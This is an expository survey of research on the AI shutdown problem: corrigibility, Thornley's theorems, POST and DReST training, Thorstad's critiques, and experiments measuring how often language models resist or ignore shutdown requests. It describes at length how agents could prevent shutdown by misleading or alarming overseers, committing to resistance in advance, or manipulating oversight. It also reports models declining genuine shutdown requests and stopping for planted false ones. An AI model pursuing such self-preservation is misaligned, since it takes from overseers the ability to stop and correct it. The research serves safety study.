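"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) lists five requirements for the utility function of an agent with a stop button. The function should give the agent a reason to shut down when someone presses the button, but no reason to prevent the pressing and no reason to cause it. The agent should build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. When nobody presses the button, it should do its normal task. Thornley reduces the problem to three conditions: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent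 or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Competence matters because developers might not use an agent that was safe but useless.

### A payoff for shutting down

An obvious idea is to reward the agent for obeying. Suppose its normal task is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and it gets a payoff *c* for shutting down if somebody does. There is a 50% chance that somebody will. Before that, the agent can mislead its programmers so that the chance falls to 10%, or alarm them so that it rises to 90%. Either trick takes effort and lowers the value of the task to 9. With these invented numbers, the expected utilities are:

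Do neither: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × *c* = 5 + 0.5*c*

Mislead them: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × *c* = 8.1 + 0.1*c*

Alarm them: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × *c* = 0.9 + 0.9*c*

If *c* is below 7.75, the agent does better by misleading its programmers than by neither misleading nor alarming them. If *c* is above 10.25, it does better by alarming them. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general. They consider a high payoff potentially very dangerous, because an agent that couldn't reach the button itself might deliberately do harm so that its programmers would press it.

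As the agent loses less utility by using the tricks, the safe range narrows towards a single value, here 10, at which the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. Stuart Armstrong developed a method called *utility indifference* for keeping an agent at that point. But an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button has little reason to keep the button working. Carey and Everitt (2023) note in *Human Control* that such an agent need not maintain equipment that it uses only for shutting down, make sure that people give it the correct instruction, or avoid building other agents that can't be stopped. A later version, causal indifference, gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown but still no reason to keep people properly informed.

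Carey and Everitt propose a stricter standard, which depends on the person as well as the agent. The agent must be obedient, shutting down whenever the person asks. It must ensure that she is vigilant, so that she asks whenever letting it continue would be worse for her than stopping it. It must also be cautious, so that shutting it down never leaves her worse off than a neutral baseline. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three requirements has an expected value for the person of at least zero. It could still manipulate her in other ways, for instance by curing cancer while persuading her to give it more computing power. Designers would also need a way to approximate requirements such as vigilance, which depend on what is good for her.

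### Preventing, leaving or causing

The theorems of Soares and colleagues apply to agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley wanted results for a wider class, including agents with incomplete preferences. He imagines an agent that can affect only the chance that someone presses its button. It has three possible acts, which he calls Prevent, Leave and Cause. The probabilities below are invented, since he requires only that Prevent makes pressing less likely than Leave does and that Cause makes it more likely:

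| Act | Button pressed, agent shuts down | Button unpressed, agent keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 10% | 90% |
| Leave | 50% | 50% |
| Cause | 90% | 10% |

Thornley calls a complete course of events a *trajectory*, roughly the life of the agent. His lotteries are over trajectories and use the agent's own probabilities. After a press, the agent faces a "pressed" lottery, *P*, and otherwise an "unpressed" lottery, *U*. The First Theorem has six assumptions:

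- The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and uses its predictions of what it would do next to evaluate what it can do now.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to interfere with the button. If two trajectories differ only in that respect, it is indifferent between them.
- Shifting probability between things it is indifferent about makes no difference to it.
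- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers *X* to *Y* exactly when it prefers a higher chance of *X*, with *Y* otherwise, to a lower one.

Suppose the agent prefers *U* to *P*. Each has three versions, because the agent's history includes the act that led there. The agent doesn't care about having interfered for its own sake, so it is indifferent between the versions of each. By transitivity, its preference for one *U* over the matching *P* extends to every *U* over every *P*. Looking one step ahead, it treats Prevent as a 90% chance of *U*, Leave as a 50% chance and Cause as a 10% chance. It prefers a higher chance of getting what it prefers, so it chooses Prevent. By the same reasoning, an agent that prefers *P* to *U* chooses Cause.

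The assumptions don't include completeness, so an agent can have gaps in its preferences and still try to prevent shutdown whenever it prefers *U* to *P*. The agent will reliably leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the two or violates one of the assumptions.

### Preferences that useful agents need

An agent might avoid the problem by having no preferences about shutdown. Thornley's Second Theorem shows why this is hard if the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and independent of what other options are available. If such an agent lacks a preference between two options, it must be indifferent between them, so anything it prefers to one it must also prefer to the other.

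Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover from 0 to 5 of them in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the length of its life is fixed. If it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2, it must prefer a short life with 4 facts to that long life. Each long life can therefore tie with at most one short life. This means at most 6 of the 36 short-long pairs can be ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30. Given the First Theorem, each of these preferences is a possible reason to interfere with the button. Real agents needn't have such tidy preferences, but the more finely an agent distinguishes better work from worse, the smaller the share of pairs that can be ties.

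The agent might still leave the button alone because interfering takes time and resources. Thornley's Third Theorem addresses how much an agent would sacrifice to interfere, and how that depends on its patience. It keeps the Second Theorem's assumptions and also requires the agent to be indifferent between two trajectories if both give it the same utility at every step and the button is either pressed at the same step in both or never pressed in either.

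Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. Suppose also that an extra day of running without discovering anything is neither better nor worse for it than shutting down a day earlier. It must then prefer discovering nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today and shutting down before tomorrow, so it would give up 50 facts today to keep running.

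The general proof concerns an agent that will give up some utility now for a larger gain later, and will refuse extra utility now if it means a larger loss later. It compares a trajectory in which the agent keeps running with one that is the same up to some step, when someone presses the button. Because the agent's preferences are complete, it must prefer one of them or be indifferent. If it prefers running or is indifferent, it would sacrifice something now to keep running and make the later gain. If it prefers shutdown or is indifferent, it would give up the extra utility now to be shut down and avoid the later loss. The proof is about preferences between trajectories, so Thornley says only that it *suggests* the agent would spend resources on controlling the button.

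The effect of patience is easy to calculate for an agent that earns 1 at every step and discounts the future by a factor *d*, so that earning 1 next step is worth *d* to it now. Running forever is worth 1 + *d* + *d*² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − *d*). Suppose shutting down is worth 0, and the agent can reduce the chance of shutdown by 0.4, say from 50% to 10%. It would pay up to

0.4 × 1/(1 − *d*)

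This is 4 if *d* is 0.9 and 40 if *d* is 0.99, so the more patient agent would give up 40 steps' earnings to keep its button unpressed. A very impatient agent, with *d* at 0.5, would give up only 0.8, but it would also be bad at any job that took more than a few steps. Thornley thinks training agents to be impatient shows some promise, if people can make sure that interfering with the button always means giving up more than the agent is willing to lose.

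Another remedy is to train the agent to dislike interfering with the button, which violates the third assumption of the First Theorem. Thornley doubts that this would give us enough assurance. An agent can keep people from pressing a button in many ways, and no simple formula covers them all, so it might learn to avoid only the ways it met in training. Its dislike might also be strong enough in every training task but too weak when it finds an unusually good opportunity after release.

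Thornley considers the other assumptions more briefly. An agent that couldn't think one step ahead would be useless, and one that didn't prefer better chances of getting what it wanted couldn't act sensibly under uncertainty. Armstrong's utility indifference makes preferences depend on the options available, but it has the problems already described. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley finds no assumption that we could clearly train an agent to violate while keeping it useful and safe to switch off. He was already working on agents that violate completeness, and that work led to POST, his proposal for agents with no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

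### What changes when someone asks

In June 2026, Thorstad argued that much more is needed before theorems like these can support fears of an AI catastrophe. He asks a narrower question than Thornley does, which is whether it is hard to build a competent agent that will stop at people's request when its actions would otherwise lead to existential catastrophe. He also drops the rule against the agent causing its own shutdown, because in such a case we might be glad if it encouraged people to stop it.

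Thorstad's main point is that a request can change a preference. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog would rather eat it, but once Thorstad has told the dog to drop it, the dog would rather drop it. In Thornley's model, the agent compares running with shutting down, but nobody has yet asked it to do either. Thorstad adds an earlier stage at which a person may ask the agent to shut down, and he argues that the request matters in two ways.

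First, a request to shut down is evidence. Suppose the agent expects its plan to be worth 10, with a 0.1% chance of a disaster worth −1,000. Carrying on is worth about 9, and shutting down is worth 0. If an urgent request from its operators raises its probability of disaster to 2%, carrying on is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2, and the agent would rather shut down. This is consistent with the First Theorem, because the agent now prefers *P* to *U* and would, if anything, cause its own shutdown. The off-switch game relies on the same effect, so this argument shares the weakness Neth found in the game. A confident or distrustful enough agent won't change its mind.

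The request also means that interfering with the button defies the person who made it, while leaving the button alone respects her wishes. An agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent between the two, so it violates the third assumption of the First Theorem. Thorstad concludes that anyone using the theorem to predict catastrophe must also argue that future agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned about them. Thornley argues that it is hard to create agents that always do what we want, but Thorstad considers this far from enough, because an agent can sometimes disobey people without being a deadly threat to them.

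Thornley answers much of this in his paper. He presents the theorems as a guide for designers, who can be no more confident that an agent won't interfere with its stop button than they are that it violates at least one of the theorems' assumptions. An agent that respects requests to stop does violate one, but a designer would still need to know that training had produced this respect and made it general and strong enough. Thornley raises the same doubts about training an agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thorstad replies that such training is necessary only if agents are otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop.

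Thornley could also point out that, under the Third Theorem, an agent may accept a loss early to control whether someone presses the button later. It might therefore act before anyone has asked it to shut down, when it has no request to learn from or defy. Thorstad could answer that an agent that cared about people's wishes would expect them to object to this too, but such an agent would need a broader respect for those wishes than obeying a direct request requires.

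A LessWrong commenter on *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems* suggested a similar workaround, which is to give an agent the goal of following instructions, including any instruction to shut down. The commenter expected developers to try this first. The difficulty about timing applies here too, because an agent whose only goal is to obey the instructions it receives may still have a reason to influence which ones it receives.

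Much of this disagreement depends on how trained agents behave in new situations. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar proved in 2023 that trained agents would be likely to avoid shutdown in some new situations if training were equally likely to produce any set of rewards that fits the training data. Thorstad rejects that assumption. He argues that today's systems learn general ideas such as theft and apply them to new cases, just as someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will also leave an unattended albino snake alone, however many other things they could do with it. That makes a general respect for shutdown requests more plausible, but it doesn't establish how strong that respect would be against a competing goal.

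### Agents that want to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest building an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. Its developers would prevent it from shutting down until it had done some useful work, so it would do the work to reach its goal. Such an agent breaks Thornley's rule against causing shutdown, but Goldstein and Robinson think its preference for shutdown could make it safer.

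One advantage is that shutdown, which could be defined for instance as computer usage below some threshold, is easier to define than human flourishing. Shutdown also leaves little room for what Goldstein and Robinson call entrenchment. An AI that wants to make at least a thousand paper clips can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it may keep making and checking them, using up resources until it competes with people for more. An AI that has shut down can't do anything more. An AI also can't easily believe by mistake that it has shut down, since it has to be running to believe anything.

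The third advantage is that the goal can work as a tripwire. Suppose developers don't want an AI to learn how to get onto the internet. They could put the instructions for shutting down on a website. If the AI got online, it would find the instructions and shut itself down, and its developers would learn that it could get online.

The main objection, from Soares and colleagues, is that an AI that values shutdown above everything else has a reason to alarm people into pressing the button, perhaps by doing harm. The agent with a very high *c* in the payoff example has the same incentive. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is not so serious. They discuss a related worry, that an AI might try to disempower people before shutting down so that nobody could interfere. They reply that a reasonable attempt at shutdown would be more reliable, and that people who noticed the plan could let the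 AI shut down. Letting it shut down would end the danger from one AI. But if people always gave way, such an AI could get what it wanted faster by making threats than by working, so it would be of little use.

Training might also give an AI the wrong goal. Developers who reward an AI for pressing a shutdown button may end up with one that values pressing the button and not shutting down. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button from the shutdown mechanism so that it could keep pressing it. An AI that wanted only a temporary shutdown might first protect itself against people who could make the shutdown permanent.

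### Experiments on language models

Schlatter and colleagues, whose experiment Benavoli and colleagues cite, asked thirteen language models to solve maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered further problems. According to Thorstad's summary, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's instructions also told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3 but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time when told to shut down even if this interfered with its task, and 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

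The models may have resisted because their instructions conflicted. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told three leading models how to comply with the shutdown request, which was to keep requesting problems as before. None of the three then resisted, even when told that the shutdown would erase them and make way for a more capable system. A drive for self-preservation should have made them resist more in that case, so the result better fits a failure to understand the request or a wish to finish the task. Thorstad adds that Schlatter and colleagues studied only one task, in which continuing did no significant harm.

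In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, reported a much larger test in *ShutdownMod*. They took recordings of AI agents at work, inserted a shutdown request partway through and asked a model to respond. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real conversations between developers and AI). They tested seven models with six wordings of the request at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could use a digital signature to check whether the request came from their operator.

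They failed to comply most often during the command-line jobs, in 3.6% of tests, compared with 1.4% for the developer conversations and 0.8% for the software repairs. Four of the seven models failed in at most 1.1% of tests on the repairs and the command-line jobs, and complied every time on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues also ran the Terminal-Bench tests with no way to check the request. In a further set, they planted a false request in a file or database result that the model read during its work, so that stopping was the mistake:

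| Model | Failed to comply, could check the request | Failed to comply, could not check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

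Much of the apparent resistance in the middle column may be reasonable caution. Fable 5 ignored 23% of the requests it couldn't check, but it obeyed when it could check them and was almost never fooled by a planted one. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a genuine request but stopped for most of the false ones. An agent that shuts down for anyone who asks satisfies the first of Thornley's conditions, but it is easy to sabotage.

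Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every case. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. In 38.6% of the failures on Terminal-Bench, the model remarked that the request looked suspicious, and in 22.0% it said that the task came first. On SWE-bench, models gave no reason in about half of the cases. Another AI system sorted these explanations, and Biyani and colleagues warn that the explanations don't establish why a model acted as it did.

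The wording of the request also affected the results. In all three collections, models complied most often when the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task. On SWE-bench, they complied least often after a warning that the model had nearly used up its budget, and Kimi K3 responded to one such warning by hurrying to finish. This is roughly what one would expect if the models preferred to complete their work, since cancellation removes the reason to finish and a tight budget makes finishing more urgent. But these tests measure what a model does after someone asks it to stop, while Thornley's theorems are mainly about whether an agent would try to influence the button beforehand. A model could comply with every request in the tests and still try to influence the button before anyone asked it to stop.

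## Training agents that have no preference about how long they run

An agent that had no preference between running on and shutting down would have no reason to interfere with its stop button. The Second Theorem shows that such an agent can hardly be useful if its preferences are complete, so Thornley gives up completeness. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The length of a trajectory is the time that passes before the agent shuts down. POST has two parts:

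- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Under POST, the fact-finding agent prefers a short life with 4 facts to a short life with 3. It has no preference between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2, and it still has none when the short life gains a fourth or fifth fact. An indifferent agent would prefer the improved short life, so this is a gap in the agent's preferences. The agent can therefore care about the quality of its work without ranking short lives against long ones.

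Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. A POST agent that can fix with certainty how long it runs therefore picks a length at random and then takes the best trajectory of that length.

### From POST to neutrality

This seems to mean that a POST agent would choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that deployed agents choose between lotteries over trajectories, because they can't be certain which trajectory will follow from an act. Resisting might make the chance of an early shutdown 1% and allowing it might make the chance 99%, but early and late shutdowns remain possible either way. He calls two lotteries "same-length" if they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths, however different those probabilities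 are, and POST permits preferences between such lotteries.

He argues that a competent agent will always face choices of this kind. If it gave some length a probability of zero, no evidence could raise that probability, and the agent would accept a bet that would lose it everything if that length came about and gain it nothing otherwise.

Three further conditions, one of which rules out cyclic preferences, extend POST from trajectories to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. The next premise is that an agent which lacks a preference between several prizes won't give anything up to change their odds. Suppose an ice cream shop gives you a free cone, a spin of a wheel decides the flavour, and you have no preference among the flavours. If the server offered to bias the wheel towards one flavour for a dollar, you would refuse. Thornley thinks you would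 refuse whether you were indifferent between the flavours or couldn't rank them. He also expects ordinary training to teach agents this behaviour. An agent that tipped the barista to get the left-hand of two identical coffees would waste its user's money, so developers would train it to stop.

For a POST agent, the different lengths of life are like the flavours. It has no preference between them, so it won't pay to make one more likely. Thornley calls this condition *neutrality*. His example is an agent whose training has failed so badly that it cares only about paperclips. Its operators want to shut it down, and resisting would use up resources worth one paperclip:

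| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late, so the neutral agent allows it.

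Thornley proves that a neutral agent never resists shutdown if two more premises hold. The first is that the agent never chooses an option when it prefers another available one. The second is that for every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good at every length and better at some length. He thinks the second premise almost always holds, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals.

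### When resisting isn't costly

The paperclip agent might build its factory on top of the only off-switch because that is the most convenient site. It would then block shutdown without using any resources for that purpose. Thornley regards this as an accident that engineers can guard against by installing several switches in different places.

The case is harder when the agent treats its own survival as evidence of its power. Suppose it thinks that if it resists and is still running later, it must be very powerful, and so could make 10 paperclips instead of 2. Resisting is now worse if shutdown comes early (0 against 1) but better if it comes late (10 against 3), so neutrality no longer determines the choice. Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore prefer to make only a feeble attempt, which would almost certainly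 fail. He adds that people can make resistance less attractive to agents, for instance by training them to dislike it. This dislike would have to be strong and reliable if it were the only safeguard, but here it needn't be.

An agent might also commit in advance to resisting shutdown. Suppose it will soon learn whether it has a chance to earn an extra $3, and people will probably shut it down before it can take that chance. It could build a robot now that will resist shutdown on its behalf, but only if the agent turns out to have that chance. In Thornley's example, this raises the agent's expected earnings in a long life from $2.50 to $3.33, because a larger share of its long lives now include the extra $3. Its earnings in a short life stay at $2. If the robot costs nothing, a neutral agent builds it.

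The agent in the example no longer builds the robot if doing so costs $1, but it would still pay up to about 42 cents if a dollar counts equally in short and long lives. Thornley expects such commitments to be expensive in practice. He also expects them to be easy to notice, because a neutral agent won't pay extra to hide them.

### How a neutral agent could be useful

Neutrality by itself says little about long-term projects. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or $3 at the next step if it is still running. The first option is better in a short life and the second in a long one, so neutrality doesn't favour either. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. An ordinary agent weights the utility *u* of an act *X* at each length *l* by the probability of that length. A Neutrality+ agent leaves the probability out:

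Ordinary agent: Σ P(*l* | *X*) × *u*(*X* | *l*)

Neutrality+ agent: Σ *u*(*X* | *l*)

Taking the dollar now scores 1 in the short life and 1 in the long one, a total of 2. Waiting scores 0 and 3, a total of 3, so the agent waits. The derivation requires the agent's preferences to be transitive and to satisfy a weak form of independence. It also requires a common scale for utilities at different lengths. Developers can set this scale by training the agent to be indifferent between a gamble that might yield an extra dollar in a short life and one that might yield it in a long life. They can also make a dollar count for less at lengths they consider unlikely.

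The resulting agent behaves as though it were certain that it couldn't affect when it shuts down. A person who believed this about their own death would still save money and learn skills, but wouldn't spend anything on trying to live longer. The agent can know that it could delay shutdown, so developers don't have to give it a false belief. The proposal differs from Armstrong's utility indifference, under which an agent acts as if shutdown will never happen and may invest in projects even when it will almost certainly be shut down before finishing them.

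### A reward for varying the length

To train agents to satisfy POST, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, devised the Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. They tested it in gridworlds, small mazes in which an agent moves one square at a time and collects coins of different values. Each run ends after a fixed number of steps unless the agent steps on a button that delays the end. The agent plays a series of runs in the same gridworld, and its reward for a coin is

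λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *c* is the value of the coin, and *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose. The number of the current run in the series is *i*, *k* is the number of available lengths, and *a* is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length as in this one. The constant λ is between 0 and 1.

Dividing by *m* makes the best short run worth as much as the best long run, even if the long run offers more coins. The other factor depends on the agent's past choices. If the agent had divided its earlier runs equally between the lengths, it would have chosen each one (*i* − 1)/*k* times. The exponent is positive for a length it has chosen more often than that, which shrinks the reward, and negative for a length it has chosen less often, which increases the reward.

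Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent always collects as much as it can. The first run earns 1. In the second run, repeating the first length earns 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, while switching earns 0.9^(−0.5), or about 1.05. Alternating would earn the most, but the agent can't plan to alternate because the runs look identical to it and it can't remember its earlier choice. If it always chooses the same length, it earns about 1.949 in total. If it tosses a fair coin each time, it earns about 2.001 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that, in any series of more than one run, a policy that maximises this reward chooses between the lengths with equal probability and collects as much as possible at each.

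They measure these two achievements separately. The Neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, a standard measure of unpredictability:

Neutrality = −Σ P(*l*) × log₂ P(*l*)

With two lengths, an agent that splits its choices 50/50 scores 1 bit, one that splits them 90/10 scores about 0.47, and one that always picks the same length scores 0. The Usefulness score compares the coins *C* that the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length:

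Usefulness = Σ P(*l*) × E[*C* | *l*] / max E[*C* | *l*]

In one of the gridworlds, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. The best available coin is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. To get the maximum score on both measures, the agent has to press the button in half of its runs and always collect the best available coin.

The 2024 study, which appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, used a simple learning method that kept a separate record for each situation. Its agents learned to be useful and neutral in nine gridworlds, and they didn't need many more runs to learn to collect coins than agents with an ordinary reward. But each agent learned in only one gridworld, so the study couldn't show whether the behaviour would carry over to a new one.

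### Neural networks and language models

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, took up that question with neural networks. They trained agents on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others, using two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C. No test gridworld was a rotated or reflected copy of one from training. They ran each combination of algorithm and reward five times and report the averages:

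| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

An agent that split its choices 79/21 in every gridworld would have a Neutrality score of about 0.75, so the DReST agents' choices were still noticeably uneven. Cullen and colleagues were surprised that these agents also scored higher on Usefulness than the ordinary agents, by 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C (the averages in the table give about 17%), even though the ordinary agents had done better on the training gridworlds. They suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from learning those gridworlds too specifically. Usefulness compares each run only with other runs of the same length, so the higher score doesn't mean that the DReST agents collected more coins overall.

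Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the coin problem. On 1,000 new prompts, it chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, and never made a wasteful choice. They then gave it 100 prompts in which it could influence a human overseer. Influencing the overseer would increase its expected reward but reduce oversight, while leaving the overseer alone would bring a higher reward at each run length. A model with ordinary training influenced the overseer 91% of the time, and the DReST model did so 47% of the time. That is much lower, but a model that had learned to choose at random would also influence the overseer about half the time.

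A later version of the experiment gives better evidence. The team fine-tuned two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts about many kinds of task. Each prompt offered a good and a bad short run and a good and a bad long run. Before training, Qwen chose long runs with a probability of 99.5% and Llama with 78.9%. After training, both chose long runs with a probability close to 50% on new kinds of task, and almost never chose a bad run.

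The researchers then used 500 prompts of a sort that the models hadn't met in training. In these, the model could pay to make a late shutdown more likely. Paying always raised its expected score but lowered its score at each length, as resisting does in the paperclip example. An agent that maximised its expected score would pay, and a neutral one wouldn't:

| Model | Mean probability of influencing shutdown | Prompts on which influencing was the likeliest choice |
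|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before DReST | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen, after DReST | 0.30 | 1% |
| Llama, before DReST | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama, after DReST | 0.23 | 0% |

If the models' choices had just become more random, both would have moved towards 0.5. Instead, Qwen moved past 0.5 and Llama moved further away from it, as the argument from POST to neutrality predicts. In further tests, Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when this improved its score at each length, and was almost indifferent when doing so carried no penalty. Llama was reluctant even when influencing shutdown was better at each length, so it may have learned a cruder rule against influencing the shutdown time at all.

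Neither model became fully neutral, because a neutral agent never gives anything up to influence shutdown. Qwen would still do so about three times in ten. By the behavioural definition, Qwen has no preference between influencing shutdown and leaving it alone, whereas the theory requires an agent that reliably leaves it alone.

These experiments also leave out most of what makes shutdown a problem. The language models chose from a list of options in an imaginary situation and were told the probabilities and scores. They had no long task to finish and didn't have to work out for themselves that they could prevent a shutdown. The researchers also didn't give any model a dangerous goal to see whether POST would contain it, although POST is meant as a failsafe for that case.

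### Thorstad's cost objection

Thorstad argues that POST makes agents much less useful than the Usefulness score suggests. Suppose a short run earns 1 coin, and pressing the button gives the agent time to earn 9. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 9. A DReST agent that chooses each length half the time averages

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5

Both agents get the maximum Usefulness score, because each collects all the coins available at the length it chooses. If the long run offered 1,001 coins, the DReST agent would average 501, which is 500 fewer than the ordinary agent. This gap has no upper limit, though with two possible lengths the DReST agent always averages at least half of what the ordinary agent earns. With ten possible lengths, only one of which offers many coins, it could earn nearly 90% less.

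Thorstad compares this agent to someone who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail for it. This reasoning ignores that paying keeps him out of jail. Thornley discusses a similar case, about paying a shady character $10 not to smash your windscreen, and replies that such reasoning is a mistake only for someone who cares which outcome occurs. You would rather lose $10 than your windscreen, but a POST agent doesn't prefer a long life with 2 paperclips to a short one with 1. This reply shows that the agent isn't irrational, but it doesn't help a user who wanted the 9 coins.

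Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. They chose it because an agent that always took the longer run would have the preference they want to remove. For everyday usefulness they rely on Neutrality+, under which agents make long-term investments and don't choose at random how long they run.

This answers only part of the objection. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of a long life if it does nothing and a 90% chance if it presses the button, and pressing costs a hundredth of a coin. Doing nothing yields 1.8 coins on average and pressing yields about 8.2. A neutral agent does nothing, because pressing is slightly worse whether its life is short or long.

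Thornley himself gives a starker example. An agent can earn its user $1 by honest work or $2 by theft, and either way it will earn another $100 if it is still running later. Theft makes an early shutdown 99% likely, and work makes it 1% likely. On average, work earns $100 and theft earns $3, but the neutral agent steals because theft earns a dollar more for any given length of run. Thornley replies that people can at least shut this agent down and retrain it to care about the law, repeating this until its other preferences are acceptable. This is a good reply when the harm is a small theft, but it wouldn't help if the agent's first reckless act did irreversible damage.

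He can also limit this drawback by having developers define shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, so that POST doesn't make an agent careless about everything that might stop it working. In one of his examples, a rubbish-collecting robot waits for a gap in the traffic, since being run over would ruin its work without changing when the signal comes. POST also doesn't keep an agent from spending longer on a job when it has the time. The drawback arises only when an agent could do more good by influencing when people shut it down. In some of these cases designers want the agent to hold back, but in others, like the theft, it ought to care about losing its operators' trust.

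Thorstad thinks that whether this loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training, and that the existing arguments don't show they are likely to resist. Someone who finds those arguments more convincing could accept his arithmetic and still want the training.

### Whether the training would last

The proposal is worthwhile only if giving an agent POST is easier than giving it good goals. Thornley expects it to be, because POST is a simple condition and because developers can see how long a run lasted and so reward the right behaviour accurately. A simple rule is also more likely to carry over to new situations. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that instilling POST robustly might be as hard as alignment itself, which would make it a poor failsafe. They plan to compare POST with other conditions.

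Greater capability could weaken the method during training. DReST produces random choices only if the agent can't tell which run it is in. An agent that found a record of its earlier runs could earn more by alternating between lengths, and would then not be learning to lack a preference. Later training with ordinary rewards might also give a neutral agent a preference about length again, since the gridworld agents trained with an ordinary reward settled on one length almost every time.

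A capable agent could also change its own preferences. Neutral agents violate the independence axiom because, as in the robot example, they can favour a plan to resist shutdown before the news arrives that they would reject afterwards. Agents that violate independence are vulnerable to money pumps, and Thornley concedes that an agent might alter its preferences to escape them. He expects this to be difficult and to take substantial resources, and thinks a neutral agent would do it in whatever way used the fewest resources, which people would probably notice. A neutral agent might also build other agents. Thornley argues that an exact copy would be neutral too, and that building a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably require a separate training process.

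Cullen and colleagues intend to move on to agents that use computers and browse the web, and to Terminal-Bench, one of the task collections that Biyani and colleagues used. The shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues suggest that the setting can matter a lot. Qwen 3.8 27B, a larger and newer relative of the Qwen model in the DReST experiment, failed to comply more often than any other model during command-line jobs, but in only 0.9% of tests during software repairs. During command-line jobs, it failed in 21.6% of tests when the shutdown request came near the start and 2.9% when it came near the end.

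## When to build superintelligence: Bostrom's timing model

Decision theorists also study people's choices about AI. One of the largest is when to launch a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) presents a series of models in which people can launch one now, later or never.

Bostrom compares humanity, deciding whether to build superintelligence, to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation could kill him at once, but without it he will die fairly soon anyway. If he waits, a better surgeon may become available, or the disease may kill him first. Bostrom prefers this analogy to Russian roulette, which opponents of building superintelligence often use. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence under human control could cure the diseases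 and slow the ageing that kill most of them.

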